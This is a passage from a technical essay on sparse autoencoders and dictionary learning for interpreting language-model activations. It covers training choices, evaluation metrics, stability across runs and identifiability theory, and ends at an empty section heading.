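It is less clear how much text is enough. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made atoms subjectively "sharper", so they used 8 billion activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives results for training on 5 million to 500 million activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In one set of runs, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions preserved 97.2% of its performance with the smallest amount of data and 96.7% with the largest. An automatic score for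 how well a description fits an atom rose only from 0.659 to 0.683. But the codes in those runs had more than 1,800 non-zero entries on average, for activations with 768 dimensions. Those codes are not usefully sparse, so I would not infer from these runs that 5 million activations are enough for a sparse dictionary.

Before training, researchers multiply all the activations from a layer by one fixed number, which McDougall and colleagues chose so that the mean squared length is 1. Activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so without this step the same penalty weight would have very different effects across layers. After training, researchers fold the factor into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in unscaled activations.

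A single factor does not correct for outliers within a layer. In many language models a few tokens, often the first in a text, produce activations with a handful of very large entries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along one direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction has a small squared error almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the other directions. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance in the other directions.

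The Qwen team excluded outliers, which are activations of extreme length, from the training data. Delisle and Tan instead subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained variance in the other directions from 32.3% to 20.2% with the same total number of coefficients. The model's next-token prediction loss when the reconstructions replaced the activations also fell slightly, from 2.50 to 2.47. Excluding outliers from training raised that loss to 2.87, because the SAE then reconstructed the outliers badly and the model depends on them.

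There is no rule for choosing the number of atoms. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries have 16 or 64 times as many atoms as the activations have dimensions, and Bricken and colleagues tried ratios from 1 to 256. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of atoms times the number of training steps, so Templeton's team ran many small experiments to find the combination that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. As computation grew, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of atoms grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

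More atoms also require more data. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) cites a lower bound on the number of samples needed to identify a dictionary. The bound grows with the square of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms quadruples it. It assumes Gaussian coefficients and noise, so it is only a rough guide for real activations.

### Training the autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat x$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

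$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b .$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and $W$ has one row per atom. The vector $b$ is an offset common to all activations, like the mean that image researchers subtract from a patch. A negative entry in $c$ acts as a threshold that the match between the activation and the atom's row of $W$ must exceed for the atom to become active. The ReLU makes every coefficient zero or positive.

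Templeton and colleagues trained all of these parameters to minimise the average of

$$\| x - \hat x \|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \, \| d_j \|_2 .$$

This is the earlier dictionary-learning objective, except that it weights each coefficient by the length of its atom rather than limiting atom length. Bricken's and McDougall's teams instead kept every atom at length one.

For each batch, the SAE computes codes and reconstructions, and gradient descent then updates the encoder and decoder together rather than alternating between codes and dictionary. McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations. They initialized $W$ as the transpose of $D$, so each row initially matched its own atom, but the two matrices could diverge during training. They also raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

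Some atoms stop firing during training. If an atom's coefficient is zero for every input, ReLU passes no gradient back to its encoder row, so the atom cannot recover. Templeton and colleagues counted an atom as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. By that definition, about 2% of the atoms were dead in the 1-million dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The 34-million dictionary was therefore eight times the size of the 4-million one but had only about 4.3 times as many working atoms, just under 12 million.

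Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead atoms to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly, which resembles Aharon's remedy for unused atoms in K-SVD. The Qwen team added a small term to the loss, with weight 1/32, that trains dead atoms to reconstruct part of the remaining error. Almost all of the team's SAEs finished with a negligible number of dead atoms, so the high proportions of dead atoms in the Claude dictionaries are probably due more to the training method of the time than to a limit on dictionary size.

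Some atoms fire on a large share of tokens, which makes it hard to say what they represent. McDougall's team penalized such atoms and eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

### What each variant fixes

The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. A ReLU encoder can also shrink them, as the one-step thresholding described earlier did when it gave the third atom a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 2 for the vector $(1.2, 1.6)$. Training can partly offset this shrinkage by enlarging the encoder weights, but the penalty still pushes coefficients below their best values.

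A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest coefficients for each token and sets the others to zero. With $K = 1$, it keeps the coefficient of 2 unchanged and reconstructs the vector exactly, as it would for a vector half as long. The researcher chooses the number of active atoms directly instead of tuning $\lambda$.

However, TopK gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of atoms. BatchTopK relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch. With an average of 64 active atoms per token and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 262,144 largest coefficients in the batch, regardless of how many belong to each token. A token's code then depends on which other tokens share its batch, so McDougall and colleagues replace the batch rule after training with a fixed threshold for each atom.

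JumpReLU uses such thresholds from the start. It sets a coefficient to zero if it is at or below the atom's threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a_j$ is the encoder's value for atom $j$ before this step. In the example, a threshold of 1.7 gives the correct coefficient of 2, although it misses the vector of half the length. The loss penalises the number of active atoms itself, the L0 count, instead of the L1 norm. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training relies on an approximation that uses values close to the threshold. In Gemma Scope 2, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the count and a target, which lets the researchers aim for a particular level of sparsity. They regard JumpReLU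 as slightly better than the alternatives at trading error against sparsity.

Without an L1 penalty, TopK does not penalise large coefficients, so an SAE can build the dominant direction from several partly aligned atoms whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan found that separate training runs arrived at different sets of such atoms. When they added a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most influential atoms that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

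Matryoshka training addresses absorption, a problem caused by sparsity. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for dogs and another for poodles. A poodle picture should activate both, but the SAE can use one fewer coefficient by building the dog direction into the poodle atom and leaving the dog atom inactive. The dog atom then means "dogs except poodles". A Matryoshka SAE divides its atoms into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct activations without the atoms outside it. General atoms in the smallest group must therefore contribute to the reconstruction without specialised atoms outside it.

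Valentin and colleagues found that a Matryoshka structure improved absorption and description scores for their K-SVD dictionaries, but the reconstructions preserved the model's performance slightly less well. The pattern was similar for SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helped the newer SAEs detect more useful concepts.

The loss in all these variants still measures squared error, which treats every direction in the activation alike. But the network may depend heavily on some small components and ignore larger ones. McDougall's team therefore gave a few SAEs a short final round of training that also penalised changes in the language model's output probabilities.

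### Reconstruction error and the number of active atoms

A dictionary's reconstruction error means little without the number of atoms it uses per token. The usual measure of error is unexplained variance, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the mean activation. Delisle and Tan measured the figures in the table on Wikipedia text, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at three layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The last column leaves out the dominant direction.

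| Layer | Atoms | Average active atoms | Unexplained variance | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16,384 | 20.2 | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 58.2 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| 13 | 16,384 | 21.5 | 16.6% | 36.2% |
| 13 | 16,384 | 61.2 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| 13 | 65,536 | 21.2 | 15.4% | 33.5% |
| 13 | 65,536 | 60.4 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| 22 | 16,384 | 23.6 | 25.7% | 34.7% |
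| 22 | 16,384 | 61.9 | 20.0% | 27.3% |

At layer 13, using nearly three times as many active atoms removes about a quarter of the error, while quadrupling the dictionary size removes less than a tenth. The choice of layer has a larger effect, at least on the total error, which is more than three times as high at layer 22 as at layer 7.

Released dictionaries are harder to compare because a few outliers can greatly change the measured error. For a Qwen-Scope dictionary with 100 active atoms at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan measured 14.9% unexplained variance over all activations. It was 27.7% after they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme norms, which the Qwen team had also left out of training. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) reports reconstruction errors of about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 and 34% for Qwen-Scope, but these figures come from different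 models and layers, so they do not show that one training method is better.

Unexplained variance can also miss changes that matter to the network. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on chat versions of Qwen3 with targets of 80 and 160 active atoms. Raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, but the model generally predicted text better from the reconstructions. More active atoms need not make a dictionary harder to interpret, since McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect on automatic description scores over the range they tried.

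### Why autoencoders displaced the classical solvers

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before settling on SAEs, which they describe as a weak form of dictionary learning. One reason was that SAEs scale easily to very large data sets, which they thought necessary to find the features of a model trained on varied text. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model cannot access. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, and a network does not solve such a problem between one layer and the next. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the network's own.

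The encoder is therefore weak partly by design, but this weakness can make it miss the right codes even where an iterative method can recover them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves this for encoders with one linear map and one simple nonlinear function, when codes have up to $K \geq 2$ non-zero entries and the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions.

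The three-atom dictionary illustrates why. Suppose the encoder row for the third atom, $(0.6, 0.8)$, must give zero whenever only the first or only the second atom is present, at any strength. The row's inner products with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ must then be zero or negative. Because the third atom is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, the row's inner product with the third atom is also zero or negative, so the row never responds to its own atom. A threshold can separate the cases only if the strengths stay within a limited range. An iterative solver avoids the problem by comparing the atoms with one another.

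The theorem proves that a gap exists but not that it is large. O'Neill and Klindt examined its size on artificial data with 16 atoms, 8 dimensions and 3 active atoms per vector. When they trained encoders to predict the true codes, one with an extra hidden layer was consistently more accurate than the SAE's encoder. Across their experiments, more elaborate methods performed substantially better with little extra computation. But on activations from GPT-2, the atoms these methods produced were only about as interpretable as an SAE's.

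Valentin and colleagues tested the scale argument by adapting K-SVD to activations. Their algorithm, DB-KSVD, computes the codes with matching pursuit. It calculates the inner products between all pairs of atoms once per round, so each later step only looks up and subtracts stored numbers. It then updates many atoms in parallel, one per processor, and shares the results before starting the next group. This is a compromise between the original one-at-a-time updates and the fully parallel version that Aharon's team had found slow and inaccurate. Each round uses a fresh batch of 65,536 activations instead of the whole data set.

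DB-KSVD took about 8 minutes to fit 4,096 atoms to 2.6 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 20 active atoms per activation. The researchers estimate that ordinary K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days. They evaluated the dictionaries on six measures from SAEBench, a benchmark for language-model dictionaries. DB-KSVD beat the standard L1 SAE on all of them except the automatic description score and one of the tests of whether a few atoms can predict a known concept. It performed about as well as newer SAE variants, except on description scores.

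They also compared DB-KSVD with a TopK SAE on the image model DINOv2, using one activation for each of about 1.3 million photographs. The table gives the results for 4,096 atoms with 32 active. Single-atom accuracy measures how well one atom's coefficient separates a class of images from all others. The description score measures how well a generated description of an atom predicts which images activate it.

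| DINOv2 version | Method | Variance explained | Single-atom accuracy | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (384 dimensions) | SAE | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |
| Small (384 dimensions) | DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| Base (768 dimensions) | SAE | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
| Base (768 dimensions) | DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD reconstructs the activations better, but individual SAE atoms correspond more closely to image classes. Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both dictionaries, so the difference comes from the atoms rather than the SAE's one-pass encoder. For a photograph of a cocker spaniel, the five most active DB-KSVD atoms all had descriptions involving dogs. For a picture of velvet, the top five included atoms for mop heads and for long, cylindrical food.

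Other results from image models are a reason for caution about both methods. O'Neill and Klindt mention an earlier study of a convolutional network in which k-means scored higher than SAEs on interpretability measures. Delisle and Tan also found the outlier problem in DINOv2's activations for small patches of each image. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

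Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods perform alike because both are near the theoretical limit. That is possible, but both methods are approximate, and they could share a weakness or the benchmark could be too coarse to separate them. The classical guarantee does not resolve this. For activations with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, it covers at most 36 active atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 26 for one of 16,384, even if the dictionary is the least coherent possible. The learned dictionaries are far from that ideal. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD produced a noticeable number that were almost parallel to another atom.

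DB-KSVD weakens the scale argument for SAEs but doesn't refute it. Its reconstruction scores levelled off after about 1.3 million activations, but Bricken and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many as DB-KSVD's full 2.6 million, and rare features may appear only in data sets that large. A Stanford AI Lab post quotes both of Bricken and colleagues' reasons for preferring SAEs, but responds only with evidence about scale and benchmark scores.

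The worry that a method might be strong enough to find features the model itself cannot extract is harder to assess. It was most convincing for Bricken's one-layer model, where little computation follows the activations. A large model has dozens of further layers, which together could extract features that a single encoder pass would miss. Whichever method finds an atom, reconstruction error cannot show whether the model uses it. Testing this requires changing the atom's coefficient and measuring the effect on the model's output.

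## Checking what activation atoms mean

Checks on an activation dictionary range from simple measurements on recorded activations to experiments that require altering the model or training dozens more dictionaries. Practitioners usually start with the simple measurements, which take less work, because a dictionary that fails them is not worth testing further. Passing them is only weak evidence that any particular atom corresponds to something the network represents.

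### Reconstruction and the model's loss

The first two numbers are the unexplained variance and the average number of active atoms. Either can rule a dictionary out. If the unexplained variance is large, the atoms miss much of the activation, and nobody can read a code with a thousand active atoms. But accurate reconstruction does not show that the atoms are the right ones. If the data lie along the three atoms of the earlier example, the first two atoms alone reconstruct every vector exactly, using at most two coefficients per vector.

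The next check replaces a layer's activations with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers often report the result as the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstructions, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeros usually wreck the model, so the denominator is large and almost any reconstruction scores well. With losses of 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the loss recovered is 98%.

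Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such percentages hide serious damage, and proposed measuring the training compute a model would need to reach the degraded loss. Suppose the loss is 1.7 plus a term inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. An increase in loss from 2.5 to 2.7 is then equivalent to training with about 23% of the compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, and preferred to report the plain increase in loss.

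### Automated descriptions

People can't read the examples for millions of atoms, so researchers use a language model to write a short description of each atom from texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which held-out texts activate the atom. The accuracy of those predictions is the atom's interpretation score.

The score depends on the test texts. If half of them are the texts that activate the atom most strongly and half are random, a description such as "lists of numbers" can score well just because it distinguishes passages full of numbers from the rest. It may still be useless for predicting which tokens within a passage activate the atom.

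The interpretation score also depends on the training data, and a higher score does not always mean a better dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. SAEs trained on the spread-out samples had higher interpretation scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but generally preserved the model's predictions less well. Choosing samples this way favours unusually long activation vectors. For Gemma-2-2B, the chosen activations were on average 19% to 29% longer than normal, so the higher scores came from training on less typical data.

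Even an accurate description of an atom covers only when the atom is active. Finding out what would change in the model if the atom were removed requires an intervention.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation sets one atom's coefficient to zero, which subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the activation, and then runs the rest of the forward pass as usual. Any change in the output is due to removing that atom's contribution.

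Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used ablation to test predictions made from the weights alone. To list the tokens that each atom should make more likely, they multiplied the atom by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, called logits. For one atom at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Liu and Deng counted an atom as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

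On average, 24% of atoms passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers was less sensitive to that choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last.

The ablation test used 100 semantic atoms from each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most. The control for each was a non-semantic atom from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a matched norm. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic atom changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic atoms and between 0.02 and 0.13 for controls.

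The comparison favours the semantic atoms somewhat, because it measures the token that each atom's direction promotes most, on that atom's best prompt. It confirms that the weights predict a real effect on the output, but it does not cover everything the atom does on ordinary text. An atom that fails the token test may still have an effect by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, which a list of output tokens cannot show.

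In steering, the researcher instead raises an atom's coefficient, or adds the atom to activations where it was absent, and watches the output. Success, as with the Qwen team's control over Chinese text, shows that the direction is enough to cause a behaviour. But the model may normally produce that behaviour another way, especially if the researcher had to push the coefficient beyond its usual range. Atoms also differ in how well they steer. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that an atom's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will work.

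The SAEBench benchmark also includes intervention tests. One removes the atoms most associated with a class and checks whether only that class's classifier loses accuracy. Another checks whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes.

### Usefulness against simple baselines

A dictionary might be useful even if it is an imperfect list of the network's features. The standard test of usefulness is to use the dictionary to detect a known concept, such as harmful intent in a prompt, and compare the results with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples.

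Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this comparison on 113 data sets. They focused on conditions where an SAE ought to help, namely little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE-based probes beat ordinary methods on some data sets. But adding them to the ordinary methods and picking the best method for each data set gave no consistent improvement over choosing among the ordinary methods alone. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simpler methods did about as well.

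Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from their training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE atoms did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then lowered the priority of SAE research.

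Defenders of SAEs can reply that training a probe requires knowing the concept and having labels for it, whereas a dictionary may reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. This is a fair account of what dictionaries are for, and neither study tests it directly. But defenders who make this argument give up the original hope that atoms would be the network's own variables and so would generalise better than a fitted probe.

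Absorption is one reason a single atom can be a poor detector. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which is not open to dispute. They found atoms that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on certain words starting with S, such as "short". A more specific atom for "short" had absorbed the "starts with S" direction. A linear probe could still detect the letter from the activation, so the information was present.

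Descriptions based on an atom's strongest examples will usually miss such gaps, because the atom fires in all of those examples. More training does not close the gaps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data*, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary recovers the network's features, a second run with different random starting weights should recover them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their atoms, and the same problem appeared in several layers of three language models. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, but not a list of the features the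 model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual atoms reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, on GPT-2 activations. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average atom reappeared in roughly three-quarters of the runs.

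This is much better than 30%, though the two figures are hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose used a far larger model, Llama 3 8B, and a dictionary with eight times as many atoms, and they required the encoder weights to match as well as the atoms. Gerasimov's runs also saw the same data in the same order, which removes one source of disagreement.

The training method matters too, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show.

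| SAE type | Average active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable atoms but the worst reconstruction, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones. JumpReLU matches the reconstruction of an 80-atom TopK code with about a third as many unstable atoms, but uses a few more active atoms. Delisle and Tan's results with a small L1 penalty, described earlier, suggest that much of TopK's instability is avoidable.

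Training on more data increases the fraction of atoms an SAE shares with a reference SAE, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data* compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million activations. It counts an atom as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights are both matched to the same reference atom with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction rose from 2.2% with 5 million activations to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. ReLU SAEs went from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range. Without the similarity threshold, 67% of the BatchTopK atoms already met the matching requirement at 5 million activations.

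Loosely matched atoms can respond to unrelated things. In one printed pair with a middling similarity, the small-data atom responds to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both atoms respond to comparatives followed by words such as "than". Two of the three printed pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same initial weights. If they did, the percentages probably overstate how well independent runs would agree.

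Gerasimov and colleagues trained for much longer, up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8%. So insufficient training explains only part of the disagreement.

The team responds to the pessimistic reading by arguing that the unstable atoms matter less. These atoms are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concern word fragments or punctuation. The team also compared the effect of deleting stable atoms from the codes with that of deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the stable atoms did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even though the larger unstable group was active more often in total.

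The unstable atoms can differ between runs and still span the same subspace. If several features have directions that all lie in one plane, one run might cover the plane with atoms at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with atoms at 60°, 180° and 300°. No atom in one set closely matches an atom in the other, but both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, while atoms for the planar ones reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

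In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms were close to those from another run. This is weaker evidence than the plane might suggest, because the unstable atoms effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of an atom's squared length. The team also says its results do not prove that every unstable atom arises this way. Still, a claim about a whole group of atoms may hold up even if claims about individual atoms do not.

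Pooling atoms from several runs partly remedies this instability. The team removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable atoms, but the method requires several full training runs.

### Controls on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a check it passes cannot be evidence of learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes after randomising the weights in several ways. In many settings, the interpretation scores and reconstruction measures were similar to those for the trained models.

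A random transformer still receives real text, and a given word always enters it as the same vector, so an atom for that word will be easy to describe. The description is accurate, but it is about the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the atoms are and running a random network as a routine control.

Stability separates trained models from randomly initialised ones better than interpretation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply and unstable atoms dominated across a wide range of similarity cutoffs, yet many atoms still had high interpretation scores. An atom that reappears across runs has therefore passed a test that most atoms from random weights fail, but showing that the model uses it requires an ablation.

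### When the data determine the dictionary

Some disagreement between runs could persist with unlimited data and perfect training, because several dictionaries may describe the same data equally well. A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one, apart from trivial changes. Reordering the atoms is trivial, and so is flipping the sign of an atom together with its coefficients. (Most SAEs require non-negative coefficients, which rules out the flip.)

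Without a sparsity constraint, no dictionary would be identifiable, because for any invertible matrix $R$, the dictionary $DR$ with codes $R^{-1}z$ gives the same reconstructions as $D$ with codes $z$. But most choices of $R$ turn sparse codes into dense ones, so requiring sparsity can rule them out.

The theorems need two main conditions. One is that no vector has two different sparse codes. If $z$ and $z'$ each have at most $K$ non-zero entries and $Dz = Dz'$, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This cannot happen for different codes if every set of $2K$ atoms is linearly independent. A sturdier version requires

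$$\|Dv\|_2 \ge \gamma \|v\|_2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, which also excludes sets of atoms that are almost dependent. The other condition is that the data be rich enough, with each combination of $K$ atoms occurring at sufficiently varied strengths.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove from these conditions that if a dictionary of $M$ atoms describes every activation exactly with at most $K$ active, no other dictionary of the same kind can do so with fewer active atoms. One with fewer than $M$ atoms must sometimes use at least $2K$, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the same dictionary with its atoms reordered.

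The running example shows the tradeoff between dictionary size and sparsity. Representing data along the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ with one active atom at a time requires all three atoms. The first two atoms can represent the same data, but vectors along the third then need two active atoms. If the data instead contained mixtures of two atoms, the conditions would fail, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. For example, the vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ has three different two-atom codes, as computed earlier.

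Real SAEs are smaller than the hypothetical full dictionary and never reconstruct their inputs exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, an undersized dictionary still recovers the atoms most common in its training data, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn each text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of around 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while for PCA the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

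Their theory fits the finding that GPT-2's unstable atoms tend to be rare, since the atoms for rare features should be the least stable in a dictionary of limited size. It also counts against the view that all SAE atoms are arbitrary. But features common in any large body of text would also tend to persist, so the matches alone do not show that the embedding models are built from these atoms.

Hierarchies are where real data most plainly depart from the simpler theorems. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, starts from the L1 objective and asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming how the data arose. One condition can be written out for two atoms with non-negative coefficients. Let $\theta$ be the angle between them, and let $\bar z_2$ be the second coefficient minus its average. Then $-\cos\theta$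 must lie within the range of

$$\frac{\bar z_2}{|\min \bar z_2|}$$

over the inputs for which the first atom is off.

If the first atom represents dogs and the second represents poodles, the poodle coefficient is zero whenever there is no dog, so the fraction is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two atoms must point the same way. Separate dog and poodle atoms, with the second active only when the first is, can therefore never be optimal. Two unrelated features that are each absent at least half the time easily satisfy the condition, because either can be present or absent while the other is absent.

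The reason is the L1 penalty. If "dog" and "poodle" are perpendicular directions of length one, representing a poodle with a coefficient of 1 on each gives an L1 norm of 2. A single unit-length atom halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Merging the two therefore lowers the penalty, which is the absorption described earlier. The penalty also causes feature splitting, in which several narrow atoms in a larger dictionary replace one broad atom in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, which split into atoms for its digits, its letters and other parts. Dorrell points out that the absence of the broad atom is not evidence that the network lacks the broad concept.

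Dorrell predicts that splitting continues as the dictionary grows, until every direction in the data has its own atom. This is because, as noted earlier, when atoms have length one, the code with the lowest sparsity penalty for a vector is a single atom pointing in the same direction. Peng and colleagues instead predict that broad atoms lost in medium-sized dictionaries return in larger ones. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, some broad atoms did disappear and return, and recovery at every level was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 atoms.

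The two predictions rest on different objectives. Dorrell's penalizes the size of every coefficient, so merging atoms always reduces the penalty. Peng's allows up to $K$ active atoms without penalty, and its restricted isometry condition rules out the nearly parallel atoms that endless splitting would produce. Ordinary training does not enforce that condition, and it can fail in practice, as it does for DB-KSVD, which learns nearly parallel atoms. The sparsity level probably determines which prediction is closer in a given case.

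Activations may break the conditions in other ways. Features that share a plane, like those in Gerasimov's artificial data, fail the independence requirement if a code can contain two of them. No method that uses only the activations can distinguish two features that always occur together. Some concepts may occupy several dimensions, with no preferred set of directions inside them. *Diminishing Returns of Data* proves that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same atoms, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, and more data does not guarantee either assumption.

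Dorrell's conditions can at least serve as a diagnostic. Real SAEs satisfied them on their training data and violated them more as the test data became less like it. Someone who trains a dictionary on web text and uses its atoms to interpret activations from medical records can expect the atoms to fit less well.

### The method's standing in late 2026

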